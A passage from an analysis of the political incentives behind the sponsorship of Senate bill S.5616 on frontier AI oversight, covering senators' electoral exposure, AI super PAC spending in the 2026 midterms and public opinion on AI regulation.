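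The main audience for cosponsorship may be colleagues rather than voters. Kessler and Krehbiel, in *Dynamics of Cosponsorship*, contrast the view that cosponsorship is easy position taking with the view that members who sign early are sending information to colleagues. Koger (2003) interviewed members and their staff for *Position Taking and Cosponsorship in the U.S. House* and also describes cosponsorship as a signal. When a defense specialist cosponsors a weapons bill, other senators learn that someone with relevant knowledge has looked at it and approves.

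Such signals seem to help, especially across party lines. Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, found that between 1973 and 2016, members who drew a larger share of their cosponsors from the other party were much more successful at getting their bills through Congress. A senator who wants to pass bills therefore has a reason to seek partners like Romney's whether or not an election is coming. Colleagues also have a reason to be careful about signing on, because, as Campbell points out, cosponsoring a badly written bill can damage a senator's reputation in the chamber.

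### What to expect for an obscure bill

If hardly anyone outside Washington hears about a bill, supporting it might raise a senator's chance of defeat by 0.02 percentage points in a close race and 0.004 in a safe seat. For a senator who values staying in office at 100, as in the earlier example, the expected losses are 0.02 and 0.004. A retiring senator has no electoral loss. If helping with the bill takes effort worth even 0.5, effort matters at least 25 times as much as the election for all three senators.

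On these assumptions, senators who are retiring or hold safe seats should be only slightly more willing to cosponsor such a bill than senators in danger of losing. A vulnerable senator might even cosponsor more readily, since a bill against AI-assisted terrorism is easy to mention in a letter to voters worried about that threat. Supporters should differ from other senators mainly in their interest in the subject, relevant committee work and good relationship with the sponsor.

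Leading the bill is different because it takes much more work. The research on effort suggests that retiring senators do less of this work on average, so one who spends his last year writing a complicated bill probably cares about it unusually strongly. Retirement may still have helped by freeing Romney from campaigning and fundraising. But it also made the bill less likely to succeed, since the person who knew it best would not be in the Senate to reintroduce it.

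Support for an obscure bill also doesn't reliably predict what senators would do in a real vote. The trade bills that Conconi and colleagues studied had well-organized opponents and reached recorded final votes, and an approaching election clearly affected how legislators voted on them. If an AI bill came close to passing, companies that opposed it could spend money to make voters notice, and the electoral penalty could rise from 0.02 to a level that a vulnerable senator would take seriously. A retiring senator's freedom from that pressure would then matter far more than it did in December 2024.

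## How exposed the five sponsors were to voters

Only one of the five sponsors of S.5616 was leaving the Senate. Of the other four, King faced re-election less than seven months after he signed the framework, and Hassan represented a state that either party can win. This counts against the idea that senators backed the proposal because voters could no longer punish them.

The margins below are leads over the runner-up, in percentage points. The column on primaries is a judgment, explained after the table.

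| Senator | Last win before April 2024 | State's 2024 presidential vote | Danger in a primary | Next election after April 2024 | Position on April 16, 2024 | Position on December 19, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney (R-UT) | 32 points (2018) | Trump by 22 | Real, had he run | None | Retiring in under nine months | Fifteen days from leaving |
| Reed (D-RI) | 33 points (2020) | Harris by 14 | Low | 2026 | Two and a half years from an election | Just under two years from an election |
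| King (I-ME) | 19 points (2018) | Harris by 7 | None, as an independent | 2024, then 2030 | In the middle of a campaign | Six weeks past a 17-point win |
| Moran (R-KS) | 23 points (2022) | Trump by 16 | Some | 2028 | Four and a half years from an election | Just under four years from an election |
| Hassan (D-NH) | 9 points (2022) | Harris by 3 | Low | 2028 | Not yet a sponsor | Just under four years from an election |

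Conconi and colleagues, in their study of trade votes, required a 60-point margin for a seat to count as safe, and none of the five sponsors had one. By everyday standards, Reed's and Moran's seats were safe in a general election, King's was fairly safe, and Hassan's was competitive.

### Romney's retirement

On September 13, 2023, six days before the AI hearing, Romney announced that he would not run again. He was 76 and pointed out that he would be in his mid-80s by the end of another term. Price (2023) wrote in *‘It’s time for a new generation of leaders’* that Romney had won easily in 2018 but could expect more resistance from his own party this time. He had voted to convict Trump in both impeachment trials. After the second vote, Utah Republican activists booed him at a party gathering, and a motion to censure him narrowly failed.

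Romney might still have won the nomination. Two polls in the summer of 2023 put him ahead of every named Republican rival, with 30% and 44%, though 39% of respondents in the first were undecided. The contest to replace him suggests that his party was divided. At the 2024 state convention, delegates gave 70% of the final-round vote to Trent Staggs, a mayor whom Trump had endorsed, and 30% to John Curtis, a more moderate congressman. In the primary, ordinary Republican voters chose Curtis over Staggs by 16 points.

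Retirement therefore freed Romney from a real electoral danger, but an AI bill would have added very little to that danger, because any Republican who wanted to defeat him could already campaign on his two impeachment votes. He cast those votes years before he announced his retirement, which suggests that he was willing to take political risks while he could still run.

The order of events also gives little support to the retirement theory. Romney warned publicly about AI and smallpox in August 2023, the month before he announced his retirement. This is only weak evidence that his concern about AI came first, because he may have already decided to leave.

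Even though he was leaving the Senate, Romney still had reason to care what Republicans thought of him. In 2024 he refused to vote for Trump but declined to endorse Kamala Harris, because he wanted to stay able to help reshape the Republican Party, according to WNYT's *Mitt Romney’s Senate exit may create a vacuum*.

Romney's retirement probably had more influence on when he filed the bill. Utah Policy's *Mitt Romney*, a list of his office's announcements, includes a child tax credit bill in late September 2024 and a bill on competing with China in November. He gave his farewell address on December 5 and introduced the AI bill two weeks later. He had little time to pass any of these bills and seems to have been putting unfinished work on record before he left, whether or not it was controversial.

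### The four who stayed

King fits the theory least well. He signed the framework 203 days before Maine voted. As an independent, he had no party primary to lose, but he faced both a Republican and a Democrat in November. He won with 52% of the vote to the Republican's 35%, compared with 54% to 35% in 2018. Many things could have caused so small a decline, and the framework, which few voters had heard of, is one of the less likely. The race was never close, so he did not risk much. But if he had thought the framework could hurt him, he could have waited and joined in December, as Hassan did.

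When the senators introduced the bill, King was nearly six years from his next election, in November 2030. He will be 86 then, so he may already have been in his last term, though he had not said so.

In December 2024, Reed was closer to an election than any other sponsor who was staying in the Senate. He was also one of the senators in the study by Conconi and colleagues who backed trade bills only when an election was far off. S.5616 was introduced 15 days before the last two years of his term began. He apparently did not revive it during those two years, which would fit with him growing cautious as an election approached. But Moran and Hassan, who did not face election until 2028, apparently did not revive it either, so Reed may have let it drop for another reason.

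Reed won the Democratic primary in September 2026 with 77% of the vote against two opponents. On November 3 he beat Raymond McKay, a Republican, by 66.8% to 29.3%, a margin of 37.5 points and more than four points wider than in 2020. Rhode Island Democrats rejected their own governor, Dan McKee, in the same primary, so they were not simply loyal to incumbents that year.

The bill evidently did Reed no serious harm, but his victory is weak evidence that sponsoring it was politically safe. His opponent, McKay, had spent about $200,000 by mid-October, compared with Reed's $4.9 million, and could hardly have afforded to tell voters about a bill that had expired almost two years earlier.

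Moran was the only sponsor who might have to face Republican primary voters again. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and S.5616 used the same compute threshold as that order. A challenger could have accused Moran of trying to save a Biden policy. Moran could easily have answered that the bill was mostly about terrorists and hostile states, and the 2028 primary was more than three years away.

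His general election looked safer in 2024 than it does now. In November 2026 Kansas voters replaced his Republican colleague, Roger Marshall, with Adam Hamilton, a Democrat. Marshall had won by 11.4 points in 2020 and lost by 5.4, a swing of 16.8 points. The same swing in Moran's seat would give:

23.0 − 16.8 = 6.2 points

Moran would still win, but the seat would not be considered safe. He could not have known this when he signed the framework in 2024, so it does little to explain his decision. But it is a reason to treat his last margin as an imperfect measure of the risk he was taking.

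Hassan had the most exposed seat of the five. She first won it in 2016 by 1,017 votes. She won by nine points in 2022, but the same voters re-elected New Hampshire's Republican governor, Chris Sununu, by more than 15 points that day.

She joined only after the 2024 election, but she was not on the ballot that year, and her own next election was far away in both April and December. Her work with Romney is a better explanation for her joining than caution about voters. They had led the AI hearing together, and in September 2024 they introduced a bill on pandemic relief fraud, according to Utah Policy. She does not seem to have explained publicly why she was missing from the framework.

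### Senators who did not sign

Ten senators, including Romney, reached the end of their terms on January 3, 2025, without having won another. The other nine did not sponsor the bill:

- Ben Cardin, Tom Carper, Joe Manchin, Kyrsten Sinema and Debbie Stabenow had chosen to retire.
- Sherrod Brown, Bob Casey and Jon Tester had lost in November.
- Mike Braun had just won the governorship of Indiana, so he still had voters to please.

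Carper and Sinema, who did not sign, are the most useful comparisons. Both sat on the Homeland Security Committee, whose subcommittee had held the AI hearing, and, like Romney, they did not face another Senate election.

One of the ten departing senators sponsored the bill, or 10%, compared with four of the other 90, or 4.4%. The first rate is more than twice the second, but it depends entirely on Romney. If the Senate had picked its five sponsors by lottery, the chance of including at least one of the ten would have been:

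1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.42

A result that would happen by chance 42% of the time is no evidence that departing senators were more willing to sign. Counting JD Vance and Marco Rubio, who were about to leave for the Trump administration, as departing raises the chance to 48%. The result is just as weak as evidence that departing senators were not more willing, because a group of five would often have looked like this one even if they had been several times as likely to sign as everyone else.

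Safe seats explain even less, because dozens of senators with seats at least as safe as King's did not sponsor the bill. One was Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who had won by more than 30 points in 2020. He served on the Armed Services Committee with Reed and King and helped run the AI working group that received their letter, so a safe seat and knowledge of the subject were not enough to make him a sponsor. He may have preferred to work through his own group's roadmap, and the group's other three leaders did not sponsor the bill either.

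The sponsors were also not a random sample of senators. They chose to take part, and Romney or his colleagues may have approached only some senators. A list of those who declined, with their reasons, would be far better evidence of the political risk than the list of those who agreed, but no such list is public.

These five cases show only that some senators who have to face voters will sponsor such a proposal. King did so in an election year, and Hassan did so while representing a competitive state. The cases cannot show how much retirement or a safe seat changes the odds of sponsorship, or whether Romney would have led the effort if he had been running for another term.

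### Stronger proposals from senators who stayed

Several senators have proposed tougher measures than S.5616 while expecting to remain in office. The margins in the next table are rounded.

| Senator | Measure | Most recent win at the time | Time until next election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R-MO) | Licensing outline, September 2023 | 6 points (2018) | 14 months |
| Blumenthal (D-CT) | Same outline | 15 points (2022) | Over 5 years |
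| Hawley | Testing bill, September 2025 | 14 points (2024) | Over 5 years |
| Blumenthal | Same bill | 15 points (2022) | Over 3 years |
| Sanders (I-VT) | Ban on superintelligence, September 2026 | 31 points (2024) | Over 4 years |
| Schiff (D-CA) | MONITOR Act, December 2026 | 18 points (2024) | Almost 4 years |

Hawley's first proposal is a better test than anything Romney did. Hawley called for licensing AI developers 14 months before his own re-election, and he had won his only previous Senate race by six points. Missouri had since become more Republican, and he probably did not expect a close general election, but he still had a Republican primary ahead of him. His proposed licensing system was also broader than the framework's. He won re-election in 2024 by about 14 points.

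By September 2026, supporting AI regulation meant disagreeing openly with the president. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes Trump as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders for a vote on their bill at about the same time.

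Sanders went further on September 3, when he first proposed a ban on superintelligence and repeated his call for a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. S.5616 would not have paused any AI development, so it should have been less politically risky than Sanders's plan.

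Romney's successor, John Curtis, also broke with Trump that month. Curtis, who won the Utah seat by 31 points, joined Delaware Democrat Lisa Blunt Rochester in calling for public hearings with AI companies and a framework for regulating them, according to KSL's *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026). Like Hawley, he does not face voters until 2030.

There is a pattern here that favors a weaker form of the electoral theory. Hawley, Blumenthal, Sanders, Schiff and Curtis were all off the ballot in 2026. About a third of Senate seats were up that year, so the chance that five randomly chosen senators would all be off it is roughly:

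(2/3)^5 ≈ 0.13

This is only suggestive, since these five are drawn from the most prominent advocates and other senators worked on AI out of public view. But it fits the research on trade votes better than Romney's case does. Being a few years from the next election may be enough for senators to take up a contested subject, even if they aren't retiring.

House members are never that far from an election. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act 15 weeks before the 2026 midterms. Four others joined them at the start: Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists their surnames. That first bill offered companies relief from state laws, which made it easier for Republicans to support.

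Primary dates may also have made signing easier. By July 23, California and Indiana had held their primaries, so Obernolte and Houchin had only the general election left. But Franklin signed before Florida's August primary.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had better timing, whether through care or luck. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published the act's outline on November 19, 2026, 16 days after the midterms. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, has good reason to worry about primaries, since she won hers in 2024 by 176 votes after a recount. Beyer and Jacobs both won their 2024 general elections by about 20 points or more, and Trahan had no opponent that year. California and Utah later redrew their districts, so the 2024 results are only a rough guide to how safe Jacobs, Obernolte and Maloy felt in 2026.

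### Other reasons to sign

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the proposal carried almost no political risk for its sponsors because they presented it as national security. In the announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, each of the five sponsors mentions both protecting American security and keeping the country's lead in AI. The bill's title refers to preserving American dominance. An opponent of the bill would have had to explain to voters why the government should not check whether a chatbot could help terrorists.

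This framing helps explain why the bill had sponsors from both parties. It also weakens the theory about retirement, since a senator doesn't need protection from voters to back something they would probably like. But it doesn't explain why the other 95 senators didn't sponsor the bill, since more of them might have wanted to if it was popular and harmless. The most likely reason is that the bill was filed two weeks before the end of a Congress, so sponsoring it was hardly worth even a few hours of their staff's time.

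Committee work explains the choice of sponsors reasonably well. Reed and King sat on the Armed Services Committee, where they dealt with nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. King's office used the bill to advertise his record, and its *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024) calls him one of Congress's leading experts on cyber defense. King would have been less eager to attach his reputation to the bill if he had thought it might hurt him. Romney and Hassan had heard the scientists' warnings in September 2023. But only two of the 25 members of Armed Services signed, so even senators with relevant expertise were unlikely to sponsor the bill.

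The five sponsors could expect little credit or blame from voters in 2024, because hardly anyone outside Washington was paying attention. KSL, in Romney's home state of Utah, covered the framework that April and quoted no opponents. By contrast, in September 2026 Barack Obama was urging Democrats to campaign on AI and Trump was blaming "negative forces" for raising the subject, according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

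Four of the five senators had taken their position publicly in April, before the election, in a framework that included a license and was stricter than the December bill. This is evidence against the view that they chose December, when the election was over and a vote on the bill was impossible, to avoid voters. If fear of voters had shaped the proposal, it would have made more sense to publish the milder version before the election and save the license for afterward. The framework was safer in one respect, because it was short and vague, while the bill spelled out fines and prison terms that an opponent could quote. Still, nobody who signed in April dropped out in December, and only one senator joined after the election.

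Personal conviction best explains Romney's involvement. He raised the danger before he announced his retirement, led the work for more than a year, and spent some of his last days in office on a bill with almost no chance of passing. There is less evidence about the others' motives. Hassan had raised both misuse and loss of control at the hearing, but Reed, King and Moran may just have agreed to help a colleague with something they thought sensible. These explanations also overlap, since a strong interest in national security could have led a senator both to join a defense committee and to worry about AI-assisted weapons.

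### What the senators have said

None of the five sponsors mentioned a political downside in their statements on the bill's introduction, and there seems to be no interview, speech or staff account in which any of them describes pressure over it from voters, donors or party leaders. This silence is only slight evidence that the downside was small, because politicians seldom say they are taking a political risk on an obscure subject, and their aides rarely discuss such calculations in public.

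Two years later, Romney's successor, Curtis, came closest to acknowledging pressure from voters. He and Blunt Rochester wrote that Americans deserved a Congress with "the wherewithal to cross the aisle and overcome political pressures", KSL reported. They did not say who applied that pressure, and since they saw "no clear partisan divide" on AI, they may have meant companies or party leaders more than voters.

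Romney has returned to the subject as a private citizen. On November 24, 2026, he complained on X that the United States had rushed AI without safeguards to beat China, while selling China the chips it needed to catch up. He added that this "smells of profit, corruption and perhaps worse", according to KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*. The post is much angrier than his 2024 promise that his bill would preserve the country's competitive edge, and he no longer seemed willing to accept competition with China as a reason for going without rules.

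The post is evidence that he was sincere, since he had no bill to promote and no office to win. It is weaker evidence that leaving the Senate freed him to speak, because he had already called himself terrified of AI as a senator, and later events, including the break-ins of 2026, had given him more to be angry about.

### What the bill lost with Romney

When Romney left the Senate, the bill lost its sponsor and one of its two Republicans. It also lost an experienced negotiator, whom WNYT credits with leading the talks that produced a $550 billion infrastructure law and a major COVID-19 relief package. The AI bill needed similar negotiation to win Republican votes for a new federal office and Democratic votes for a system without licenses.

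Romney had hoped the bill would be a starting point for Congress and "the incoming administration", but he was poorly suited to persuade that administration, having just refused to vote for Trump. Once Romney had left the Senate, Moran could have reintroduced the bill without one of Trump's best-known Republican critics as its lead sponsor. Moran was also the sponsor best placed to do so, because he belonged to both the new majority and the Commerce Committee.

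The change of majority also hurt the remaining sponsors. Reed, who had chaired Armed Services for four years, became its ranking Democrat on January 3, 2025, and Republicans gained control of scheduling hearings. Even if Romney had stayed, he would have had to persuade Cruz, the new Commerce Committee chairman, to take up a bill that Cruz had little reason to like.

Romney's seat went to Curtis, who was not an opponent of AI rules. Curtis joined the Commerce Committee, where Romney had never served, and could have put pressure on its chairman. But he was new to the Senate and had not helped write S.5616. When he called for action in September 2026, he asked congressional leaders to start with public hearings, three years after Romney had helped lead one. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, would not commit to holding any.

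## Campaign money and public opinion as sources of political cost

The first large campaign fund to punish legislators for regulating AI started eight months after the five senators introduced S.5616 in December 2024. By the November 2026 midterms, groups on both sides of the AI debate had spent more than $70 million on congressional races, and most of it came from groups that want stronger rules.

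### Lobbyists and the crypto example

In 2024 AI companies mainly tried to influence Congress through lobbying. As many as 100 IBM executives went to Washington that June to talk to lawmakers about AI legislation, Roll Call reported. IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress in 2023. That figure covers every subject, and federal disclosure forms don't break it down, so nobody outside the company knows how much concerned AI.

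Lobbying can weaken or stop a bill, but it doesn't directly lose a senator votes. A senator who ignores a lobbyist has to worry about the next election only if the lobbyist's employer might spend money on it.

The cryptocurrency industry showed in 2024 how campaign money can impose a political cost on an industry's opponents. It used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counts $132.9 million in crypto spending on 67 House and Senate seats that year, including $40.1 million on the Ohio Senate race. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat whom the industry opposed there, lost. The main crypto super PAC, Fairshake, immediately took credit (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Brian Armstrong of the crypto company Coinbase boasted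 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (quoted in White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

Brown might have lost without any crypto money, since Ohio also voted comfortably for Trump. But other politicians only had to believe Fairshake's claim that its spending defeated him to become more careful. S.5616 appeared six weeks after Brown's defeat, so its sponsors could have foreseen that AI companies might copy Fairshake's approach. None of the sponsors would face voters before 2026, and no AI group had yet threatened to spend against politicians in this way.

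### Leading the Future and its rivals

Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*).

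Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That summer, White's newsletter, Citation Needed, found only $75.8 million in the network's three super PACs, one of which supports Democrats and another Republicans. Much of the difference may be in affiliated organizations such as Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

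A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, who had welcomed S.5616 as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads its Democratic arm. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

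The two networks disagree less about safety rules than their attack ads suggest. Both accept some guardrails, and their main dispute is over preemption of state laws, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. S.5616 left state laws alone but let the government ban a model, so it is hard to say whether Leading the Future would have attacked the sponsors of a bill like it.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

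Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and former computer engineer, as its main target. He had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, and was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. The Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, would effectively decide the race.

Leading the Future spent about $8.15 million against Alex Bores, while groups that favored regulation spent $19.26 million for him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Estimates of the spending for him vary with the groups included, but all exceed Leading the Future's spending. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, while Sledge's total of $21.3 million for Public First and Leading the Future combined implies roughly $13 million for Public First.

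Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator, by 35.0% to 39.1%. A shift of just over two points from Lasher to Bores would have reversed the result, so the attack ads may have been decisive. But Lasher was already the favorite, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million to help him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Adding that to the attack ads gives:

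$8.15 million + $10 million = $18.15 million

This is close to the $19.26 million spent for Bores, so the outside money on the two sides nearly balanced.

Leading the Future also failed to get a congressman who opposed regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told both sets of companies that he would not take his "cues" from them. Bores kept campaigning for AI rules after his defeat, and in September he signed the letter in which ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards.

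### What the midterm money bought

Gage, using figures from Transformer's campaign finance tracker, puts AI super PAC spending at $72.3 million by November 6. Groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted safety rules or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million, or 61%. White's guide covers a different list of groups and gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. Neither total includes all spending by politically active nonprofits.

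The groups' overall win rates are a poor guide to their power because a group can easily back candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake reported backing the winner in 86 of its 93 races in 2026. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to losing candidates.

According to Irwin's *What the first AI elections tell us*, Leading the Future also favored near-certain winners, while Public First put more money into close contests, so their results in competitive races are more informative. The races below include the Bores primary and most of the races with AI money that White covered the morning after the election.

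| Group | Race | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | New York 12th District, against Bores | $8.15 million | Bores lost the primary |
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate, for Darline Graham | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1st District, for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost in November |
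| Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative ally | Michigan Senate, for Mike Rogers | Just over $1 million | Rogers lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Iowa Senate, for Ashley Hinson | $171,000 | Hinson lost |
| Public First | Colorado 8th District, against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Public First | Alabama 2nd District, for Rhett Marques in his primary | $960,000 | Marques lost in November |
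| Public First | Nebraska Senate, for Pete Ricketts in his primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won in November |
| Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | North Carolina 1st District, against Buckhout | $612,000 | Buckhout lost |

All six candidates opposed by Tomorrow Together and all five opposed by the Guardrails Alliance lost, Gage reports. Both groups wanted stricter rules. But Democrats won almost everywhere that night, and AI-skeptic groups had mostly attacked Republicans. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that by late October these groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Most groups that attacked vulnerable Republicans that year would have had a good record, regardless of their ads' message on AI.

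There seem to be no reports of AI super PACs spending money for or against Reed, King, Moran or Hassan. They could still have spent a small amount, since these groups gave modest sums to many safe candidates. Reed was the only one of the four on the ballot after the networks formed, and spending had little chance of changing the result of his race.

AI groups did spend money on the other senators from Maine and Kansas. The Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 on Susan Collins, King's Republican colleague, and AI groups spent $81,000 on Roger Marshall, Moran's colleague. Both senators lost. In Kansas, the Alliance ran an ad that praised AI and warned about politicians who wanted to regulate it. Moran might face this kind of attack in a primary.

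### Fear among legislators whom nobody attacks

Bores's opponents tried hard to hurt him politically, while most legislators have faced only the possibility of such a campaign. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these super PACs partly aim to send a signal to other politicians. He said Leading the Future is warning that it will target anyone who pushes for AI rules without consulting the industry. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores said the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress.

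A small chance of a large attack can matter more than the bill itself. Suppose a senator thinks that leading an AI bill carries a one-in-20 chance of provoking a campaign like the one against Bores, and that the campaign would raise the chance of defeat by ten percentage points. The added risk is:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or half a percentage point

If staying in office is worth 100, as in the earlier examples, the expected loss is 0.5. For a senator in a close race, the expected loss from an obscure bill without such a threat was only 0.02. The threat makes the expected loss 25 times as large, even though the senator will probably never face an attack ad.

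This is cheap for the donors. Leading the Future spent its $8.15 million once, but all 535 members of Congress could see what happened, which works out to about $15,000 per member. The network's reserves can also have an effect without being spent. In July it still had about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), enough for nearly four more campaigns of the same size. The network could not have attacked every supporter of AI rules, but none of them knew whom it would choose.

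An attack ad need not mention AI, either. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for the congressional candidate Chris Gober that called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A super PAC that opposes a senator's AI bill can likewise attack the senator over taxes or immigration. Public support for testing whether chatbots help with bioweapons would then offer the senator little protection.

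Effective threats leave little evidence, because a legislator who fears an attack never introduces the bill and the super PAC never has to spend money against them. The lack of spending against Reed or Hassan therefore does not show that supporting AI rules was safe. A simpler possible explanation is that Leading the Future had no interest in them.

There are two reasons to doubt that the deterrent was very strong. First, legislators who support regulation can hope for money from Public First when the industry attacks them. This was a realistic hope after Bores's supporters outspent his attackers, although he still lost. Second, members kept proposing bills. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the Bores primary, but its first version would have overridden some state laws, as Leading the Future wanted. Hawley and Blumenthal are stronger evidence because they pressed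 for a vote on compulsory federal testing that September.

The threat of campaign spending also depends on past victories. In the 2026 Ohio race, crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear crypto groups. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

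### How much voters care

Most Americans have been wary of AI in 2026. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said its risks outweighed its benefits, Rogelberg reports. By September, more than 75% told CNN that they had fears and concerns about its growth, according to Rouhandeh. Neither result measures support for a license or a federal test, and people who worry about losing their jobs may have no view on pathogens.

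A candidate has more reason to care whether the issue changes votes. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th, so even by the summer of 2026, few voters were likely to choose a candidate because of it.

The November exit poll seems to contradict this. According to Gage, 56% of voters told NBC that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Opinion probably did change over the summer and fall, but the questions also measured different things, since a voter can call many issues major factors but rank only one first. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, and they think it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. Hashim (2026) similarly argues in *What the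 blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes outside certain local contests.

The exit poll also combined data centers with federal oversight of AI, which a legislator can treat separately. Voters took the anti-industry side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". These campaigns were about what companies build near people's homes. A senator who supported federal oversight of AI through S.5616 but welcomed a data center might have done badly in 2026.

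Still, none of these results suggests that voters would punish a sponsor of such a bill, and the larger risk for politicians in 2026 was looking too friendly to the AI industry.

### Pressure from the White House and party leaders

Republicans have faced a different kind of pressure, from the White House. It urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Romney's home state of Utah, to drop an AI bill. He still won his state Senate primary in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). His victory shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and survive a primary, at least in one Utah district, but not how many others gave in unnoticed.

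Trump made the disagreement more public in September by calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", as Solender reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" with burdensome rules and signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

Johnson's control of the House schedule puts pressure on Republican members regardless of what voters think, since they can spend months on an AI bill that never gets a vote. Romney and Moran faced little of this pressure in December 2024 because Trump had not yet taken office.

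Industry money has apparently not added to the pressure on Republicans. By July 2026, Leading the Future's super PACs had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed. Essentially all of the $8 million was spent opposing Bores, so this is too little evidence to conclude that the network would never attack a Republican. The network may have expected the White House to discourage Republicans without any spending of its own.

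### Who faced a higher price by late 2026

For Democrats, the political cost rose and then fell. Leading the Future's formation and its attack on Bores gave them a reason for caution that Reed, King and Hassan did not have in 2024. By November, the network had lost its most expensive general election race and had just over $20 million left, while voters had become more suspicious of the industry. A Democrat who sponsored a bill like S.5616 in December 2026 probably had less to fear than a year earlier, and might gain from it. The political cost in a general election was probably somewhat lower than in 2024, although a rich opponent in a contested primary remained a danger.

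Supporting federal oversight could now hurt Republicans in a primary because it means contradicting Trump, but opposing it may hurt them in the general election. Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, acknowledged after the midterms that his party had lost ground on AI safety, and urged Republicans to write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028 (Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). If Trump took that advice, much of the party pressure to oppose oversight would disappear. Otherwise, Moran would take a greater political risk by sponsoring S.5616 now than he did in 2024, because he may face a primary in 2028 while Trump is still president.

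Retiring members have little to fear from either the money or the voters.

The threat from campaign money could also return quickly. Three gifts of $25 million provided most of what Leading the Future's super PACs had raised by the summer, and the same donors would need only a day to replace what the group spent. Hashim thinks the Democratic victory has made strong AI legislation much more likely, which would give them more reason to donate in the next Congress. Companies had little reason to spend millions against S.5616, which was going to expire in two weeks.
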